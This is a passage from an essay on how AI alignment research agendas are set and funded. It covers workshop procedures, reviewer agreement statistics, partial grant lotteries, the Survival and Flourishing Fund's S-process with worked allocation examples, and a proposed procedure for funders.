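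| Plan trials and write minority cases | 60 | A longer report |
| Write the report | 20 | No simple top ten |
| Check progress after 6 and 12 months | 55 | Someone must stay responsible |

This comes to 765 person-hours, or about 19 working weeks. If travel and accommodation cost £1,500 a head, they would add £45,000.

Before sending out an agenda, reading list or examples for the workshop, the organisers ask each participant for one or two problem statements. Each statement describes what could go wrong, what evidence there is, and what result would count as progress. The organisers group similar statements but also circulate the originals, so that participants can object if the grouping has lost something.

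Pairs made up of an alignment researcher and someone from another field then rewrite about ten of the statements for outsiders and list what each new version omits. Everyone reads the collection and privately rates how important the problems are, and the organisers keep these first ratings for comparison.

**The first day.** Participants spend the first 90 minutes making sure they understand the problems. They then split into five subgroups of six, and each subgroup takes a different problem or a different discipline's version of the same one. A subgroup made up mostly of economists or biologists should include an alignment researcher who answers questions about current AI systems but does not propose solutions. Without the researcher, the subgroup may invent something that cannot work, and if the researcher does propose solutions, it may just adopt the researcher's favourite idea.

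The subgroups work separately for three hours, meet for an hour, and then separate again for the rest of the day, because intermittent contact helped groups in the route-finding experiment. At the meeting, they share facts, failed attempts and useful parts of ideas, but do not say which proposal they think is winning. Some duplicated work is worth accepting because independent agreement between subgroups is informative.

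On the second day, after another exchange, each subgroup spends two and a half hours looking for cases in which another group's proposals would fail. Participants can add proposals until the vote. They then privately rate every proposal, scoring importance and tractability separately. They can also answer "don't know", which does not lower the average.

The organisers choose the proposals that participants disagree about most, rather than those with the highest scores, for discussion. Participants try to find out whether they disagree about the facts, about values or about what the proposal means. In the final two hours, they plan small trials for several proposals, including at least one with a low average score and a few strong supporters, and name a person to run each trial.

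In the report, the organisers print each proposal's average rating alongside the number of people who rated it, the full spread of their ratings and the number who answered "don't know". Anyone who rated a proposal far above or below the average can add half a page explaining why. For the verifiable systems in the 2025 survey, such a report would have shown five people who strongly believed that $10 million would produce progress and three who strongly disbelieved it, along with their reasons. Funders who want a short list may find this frustrating, but they can still sort the proposals by average.

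Before the workshop, the organisers ask participants what they expect to work on over the next year. Afterwards, two people who did not attend compare the workshop's proposals with earlier agendas, such as the Singapore Consensus, and mark those that seem new. After six and twelve months, the organisers ask whether anyone has spent at least two weeks on each new proposal, and what they found.

Some participants would have changed direction even without the workshop. If more suitable people apply than the workshop can hold, the organisers could fill some places by lottery and ask the applicants who lost the same questions. This would give the organisers less control over who attends. With so few people, they could detect only a large effect, but several workshops could pool their results.

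If someone tries a new direction, abandons it and publishes what went wrong, that should count as a success for the workshop. If nobody has tried any of the new directions after a year, the organisers should find out why before holding another workshop. The proposals may have been poor, or their supporters may have lacked the time or money to pursue them.

The workshop is a lot of effort if a funder only wants to know which established areas are short of money. A survey that takes specialists ten minutes per category can answer that question adequately if enough of them reply. The workshop makes more sense when the agenda will guide dozens of researchers for a year or more and the organisers are willing to publish a result that does not look like a consensus.

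## Grantmaking panels and funding rules

A workshop can put an unusual proposal on a list, but the work still needs funding. Most research funders ask a few experts to score each application and fund those with the highest average scores. This is a good rule if experts can tell which proposals are best, but studies of grant panels suggest they can do so only roughly.

### How much reviewers agree

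Researchers often measure agreement between reviewers with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites much lower figures for a single reviewer's score: 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation, 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund, and 0.29 at a Norwegian funder that had already tried to raise agreement.

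Averaging several scores helps. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With the Austrian figure, the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.51, and it takes nine reviewers to pass 0.75. An alignment funder may not be able to find nine people who understand an unusual proposal and have no stake in it.

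Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of particular reviewers, so correcting for harsh or lenient scorers would achieve little. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed slightly more than general panel members did. In a separate experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48 submitted to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded half the set. The scientists agreed poorly on every criterion in the NIH's official scheme.

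Agreement between reviewers is not always low. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* found that experts agreed closely on proposals for European research fellowships and training, even before discussing them. Some disagreement is useful, since reviewers who always agree may all be missing the same flaw, so a funder can often do more by using disagreement well than by trying to remove it.

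### What discussion adds

Panels usually discuss applications before settling on a score. Carnes and Pier (2017) compared several panels that had scored NIH applications, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, or practically none, so a different panel would have reached a different verdict.

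Opinions in a Delphi panel similarly converge whether or not the average improves. The Marie Curie paper summarises earlier studies in which discussion reduced disagreement among panel members without making the final score more reliable. A funder who sees only the final scores will therefore overestimate how much the reviewers know.

Reviewers seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at choosing among strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund 81% to 82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap comes from the scoring scale. Fundable scores ran from 1.0 to 1.9 and the rest from 2.0 to 5.0, so two reviewers could differ by a whole point on a poor application and still both reject it. Even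 so, a funder choosing among good applications has to work with reviewers who often disagree.

The paper also cites earlier evidence that reviewers focus on weaknesses and agree about them more readily than about strengths. This could particularly hurt unfamiliar proposals, because a team trying something new has more gaps and fewer preliminary results to show than a team extending last year's probe. If one reviewer announces a low score, the others may look less carefully for merits, as people did in the experiments on stated preferences.

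Panel scores are also poor predictors of what a grant will produce, at least among applications good enough to win funding. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports this result for NIH grants. Productivity is a crude measure, and a funder looking for a new approach to alignment may care more about one important result than about many papers. But the study gives no evidence that panels predict important results any better.

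### Partial lotteries

If reviewers can identify weak proposals but not rank strong ones, a funder could stop asking them for a ranking. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the University of Wisconsin–Madison's account of research by Pier and colleagues, describes a modified lottery in which reviewers weed out the weaker applications and the agency chooses at random among the rest.

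Suppose a funder has 100 applications and can fund 10. Reviewers reject 60 and agree that 5 are outstanding, which leaves 35 for the other 5 grants. An unusual proposal that always ranks just below its familiar rivals has no chance under strict ranking. In a lottery it has a 1 in 7 chance, and if the team applies three times under the same conditions, its chance of winning at least once is

1 − (6/7)³ = 37%.

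The lottery doesn't help an unusual proposal that reviewers put among the 60. It also ignores whatever reviewers know about the other 35. Suppose half of those would lead to useful work. A lottery would then pick 2.5 useful projects on average, while a panel whose picks are useful 60% of the time would pick 3. The lottery funds more varied projects but half a useful project fewer on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how different its projects are from those the panel would have picked.

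The funder also has to decide which applications are too close to separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues developed a ranking method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that accounts for uncertainty in panel members' scores (*A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking of Peer-Reviewed Grant Proposals*). A funder could use such a method to reserve the lottery for applications whose true rank might fall on either side of the funding line.

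A lottery is easy to defend as fair to applicants whom reviewers cannot rank, but it is much harder to show that it improves research. Comparing winners with losers shows what the money achieved, because chance alone decided who got it, but it doesn't show whether a panel would have chosen better projects. To test that, the funder would have to divide similar applications at random into two pools, use a lottery in one and a panel in the other, and track the results of both for years.

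### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) looks for enthusiasm instead of agreement. It organises grant rounds, mostly for Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, using a procedure called the S-process. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped to allocate money in late 2021, has described how it worked then:

1. Tallinn chooses a group of recommenders, partly at random and partly for variety. They declare conflicts of interest and read the applications.
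2. For each application, each recommender states how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money the applicant could use before more became worthless, and how quickly the value falls in between.
3. The recommenders discuss the applications they disagree about and revise their figures.
4. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each recommender, and so how much money each one directs.
5. A computer program simulates the recommenders taking turns. At each turn, a recommender gives $1,000 to whichever applicant they think would make the best use of it.

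According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the S-Process generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that all of them like.

For example, three recommenders might direct $100,000 each and rate the value of each $100,000 an applicant could receive. The evaluation project can use $200,000, and the other applicants can use $100,000 each.

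| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger evaluation, first $100,000 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Larger evaluation, second $100,000 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Improved probe | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Learning theory | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Economic model of oversight | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.0 |

A funder who goes by the averages gives $200,000 to the evaluation and $100,000 to the probe. If the recommenders allocate their own shares, Ana funds the learning theory, Ben funds the economic model and Chloe funds the evaluation. The learning theory and the economic model, which have the lowest averages, then get the probe's $100,000 and half of the evaluation's $200,000.

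Now suppose Ben thinks the learning theory would help people build dangerous systems and rates it −20. Its average rating falls to −3.3, but Ana can still fund it. Ben has to persuade Ana or hope that Tallinn intervenes.

Funding any project that at least one recommender supports rescues good ideas but also lets bad ones through. Suppose each of six recommenders independently has a 10% chance of seeing the merit in an unusual project. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, while the chance that at least four do is about 0.1%. The same figures apply to a harmful project if each recommender has a 10% chance of mistakenly liking it. The rule therefore suits research where the worst outcome is wasted money, but it is riskier for work that could do damage, such as publishing a way to make models evade their monitors.

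### The rounds from 2024 to 2026

Of SFF's twelve recommenders in 2024, six worked in a main track, three in a track on fairness and three in a track on freedom. SFF also created a simulated recommender whose valuations were the average of everyone else's. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended, so averaging still had a small role.

The Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, received its whole $213,000 recommendation from the freedom track. The main track, the fairness track and the simulated average recommended nothing for it. More than one person may have favoured the institute, since the freedom track had three recommenders. Recommenders on the other tracks may have passed over it because somebody else had already funded it, rather than because they disliked it. Three other organisations received recommendations only from the simulated average, for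 a total of $194,000.

The next round was larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations. The three freedom-track recommenders directed $13.99 million of it, although SFF had expected their track to direct $2 million to $4 million. SFF says that recommenders often crossed track boundaries that year, so not all of this money was for projects about freedom, but the amount shows how much a few people can direct when the funder trusts them.

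Nearly all the support for PIBBSS, the fellowship that recruits from other disciplines, came from this one track ($1,002,000 of $1,014,000). However, $994,000 of the total was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as PIBBSS raised equal sums elsewhere. Matching gives an organisation more than one source of money, but a project with one enthusiastic backer must still win over other donors.

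One early minority pick later gained wider support. In 2024, only the freedom track recommended a grant to Eisenstat Research Directions, for $103,000. In 2025, the main track, the freedom track and the simulated average all contributed to a $593,000 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program. The first grant may have given the researchers time to prove themselves, but SFF changes its recommenders from round to round, so the new ones may just have had different preferences.

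For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks and planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders, to reach work that earlier rounds may not have supported. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an outside tally, 86% of the previous round's money went to AI. Letting any recommender fund a favourite widens the range of grants only as far as the recommenders' interests differ, so a funder that wants new kinds of projects may have to recruit recommenders with different interests.

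### A recommender's criticisms

Mowshowitz took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s second round of 2021, which totalled $9.609 million according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Mowshowitz praised the other recommenders' honesty and effort, but thought the process rewarded applicants for being legible, meaning easy for a busy stranger to understand and approve. It helped to fit an existing cause, tell a familiar story about impact, have a record of small concrete successes and know people the recommenders trusted. Most of the money went to organisations whose application titles explicitly linked them to effective altruism, although SFF is not part of that movement.

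This is surprising in a system designed to fund what one person is excited about. Mowshowitz attributed it to the round having more money than good places to put it. An applicant could get funded without exciting anyone, by convincing one recommender that a grant was better than holding on to the money. Recommenders therefore looked for reasons to say no, such as doubts about competence or an uncomfortable association, and they could find many in an ambitious project that would probably fail.

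A shortage of time made this worse. Usually at most one recommender investigated an organisation, and not for many hours. The others relied on their existing impressions or on earlier funders' decisions. An unfamiliar team had no reputation to draw on. Mowshowitz suggested paying other people to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began.

The way recommenders entered their figures also rewarded large requests. By default, the value of money fell in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. If that last dollar is number *M*, the value of dollar *x* is

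*v*(1 − *x*/*M*),

where *v* is the value of the first dollar. For a team that can use only $100,000, the value has fallen to 10% of *v* by $90,000. For a team that can plausibly use $1 million, it is still 91% of *v* at the same point. The small team will probably not get its full $100,000, even if it needs every dollar to run one experiment. SFF was planning to let recommenders enter other curves, which would reduce this problem.

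Mowshowitz also worried that the procedure treated "not very good" and "actively harmful" almost alike, and proposed letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see. SFF's recent announcements mark grants that some recommenders publicly oppose, but the marks do not stop the grants. In 2025, SFF recommended $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio despite at least two such objections.

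These are one person's impressions of one round. Mowshowitz was a recommender again in 2024 and 2025, and presumably still thought the process worth taking part in. The criticisms suggest that a funding rule cannot protect unusual ideas if the people applying it have no time to understand them.

### What the call asks for

Funders narrow the range of proposals before review begins, because researchers read what a funder wants before deciding whether to apply. In 2025 Coefficient Giving issued a call for technical AI safety research that listed research areas. Such a list saves time because applicants can tell whether they have a chance and reviewers can compare similar projects. But researchers whose methods fit none of the areas may never apply, in which case the funder will not learn about their ideas.

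SFF has used both narrow and open calls. In 2024 it ran a separate $4.1 million round for a specific solution, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms in AI chips that could enforce or verify rules about how the chips are used. The freedom track's 2026 call is instead about how people can avoid concentrations of authority and use AI to strengthen freedom, a question that an economist, a lawyer and a chip designer could all answer.

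Naming a method is sensible when a funder has good reason to want that method developed. Putting several teams on the same hardware problem took a deliberate decision, and an open call might have produced only one team. When the funder does not know which method will work, describing the problem is safer.

The UK's Alignment Project, which describes problems in the language of several disciplines, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. It invited 101 of them to submit full applications and funded 60. The money and publicity may have attracted as many applicants as the descriptions did. The project rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage, when reviewers know least about them, so an open call can lose its variety there. If a funder protects unusual proposals only at the final meeting, most of them will already have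 been rejected.

### A procedure for a funder

The following procedure is for a funder with $10 million, 100 applications and five reviewers. The amounts are judgement calls, and the funder should adjust them to the cost of the research.

1. **Describe problems.** The call explains what could go wrong, what researchers already know and what would count as progress. It can mention promising methods as examples, preferably several unlike one another, and should say that applicants may propose something else. An outsider reads the draft and points out where it assumes a particular solution.

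2. **Score before discussion.** Reviewers privately rate each proposal's importance, its feasibility and the harm it might do, and can answer "don't know". They do this at the first stage as well as the last. Anyone who strongly favours a proposal can send it through to the next stage, whatever the others think.

3. **Record the spread.** Because an average can hide strong support, the reviewers spend most of their meeting on the proposals whose scores differ most, and exchange facts before they argue for a decision. The funder keeps the first scores. If a proposal drops sharply after the discussion, somebody writes down the reason.

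4. **Divide the money.** The funder awards $7 million by average score and $1 million by lottery among proposals too close to separate. Each reviewer directs $400,000 of the remaining $2 million to proposals the average would not fund, and writes half a page explaining each choice. If two reviewers think a proposal could do serious harm, someone outside the panel examines it before any money goes out.

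5. **Set stopping rules.** Before the work starts, each team states what result would make it stop, and by when. Someone other than the reviewer who chose the project decides whether it has met that condition. The grant includes a few months' pay after stopping, because people who would lose their salaries at once have a strong reason to find the results encouraging.

Short trials let each reviewer test more proposals with the same share of the funding. Suppose one in ten unusual proposals is worth pursuing. A reviewer who spends $400,000 on one full grant has a 10% chance of backing a good one. If the reviewer instead spends $200,000 on four six-month trials, the chance of backing at least one good proposal rises to 34% (1 − 0.9⁴), and $200,000 remains to continue it. This works only if six months is long enough to reveal which project is good. Theoretical work may need longer, so a reviewer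 might reasonably put the whole share into one theorist.

The funder should also publish strong proposals it could not afford, along with the reviewers' reasons, because a reviewer at another funder may see value in an idea that others have neglected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) does something similar, giving other donors recommendations beyond what Jaan Tallinn paid for.

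A small fund with ten applications does not need the full procedure. It can collect private scores, check how much they differ, and let one enthusiastic reviewer back a cheap trial. The procedure is also too slow for an urgent grant, such as one to keep a laboratory open for another month.

No one has shown that any of these measures produces better alignment research. The evidence on panels comes mostly from medicine and other established sciences, and concerns reviewer agreement, scores and publications. SFF's records show who received money and which recommenders supported them, but not what would have happened under another rule.

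Past grants are a poor guide to whether proposals favored by only a few reviewers are worth funding. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 funded biomedical applications from a pool of 2,063. The funder had chosen them by average score, so a proposal that a few reviewers loved and the rest disliked would usually have been rejected and would have no results to count.

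A funder could collect those missing cases by taking proposals that split its reviewers, funding half of them at random, and putting the same amount into the proposals with the next-best averages. Two or three years later, researchers who do not know how each project was chosen would judge what it had found and whether anyone else had used the findings. With 20 projects in each group, the comparison would detect only a large difference, so several funders would need to run it and pool their results. The judges would also have to agree on what counts as progress in alignment, and they may disagree about that as much as the original reviewers did about the proposals.
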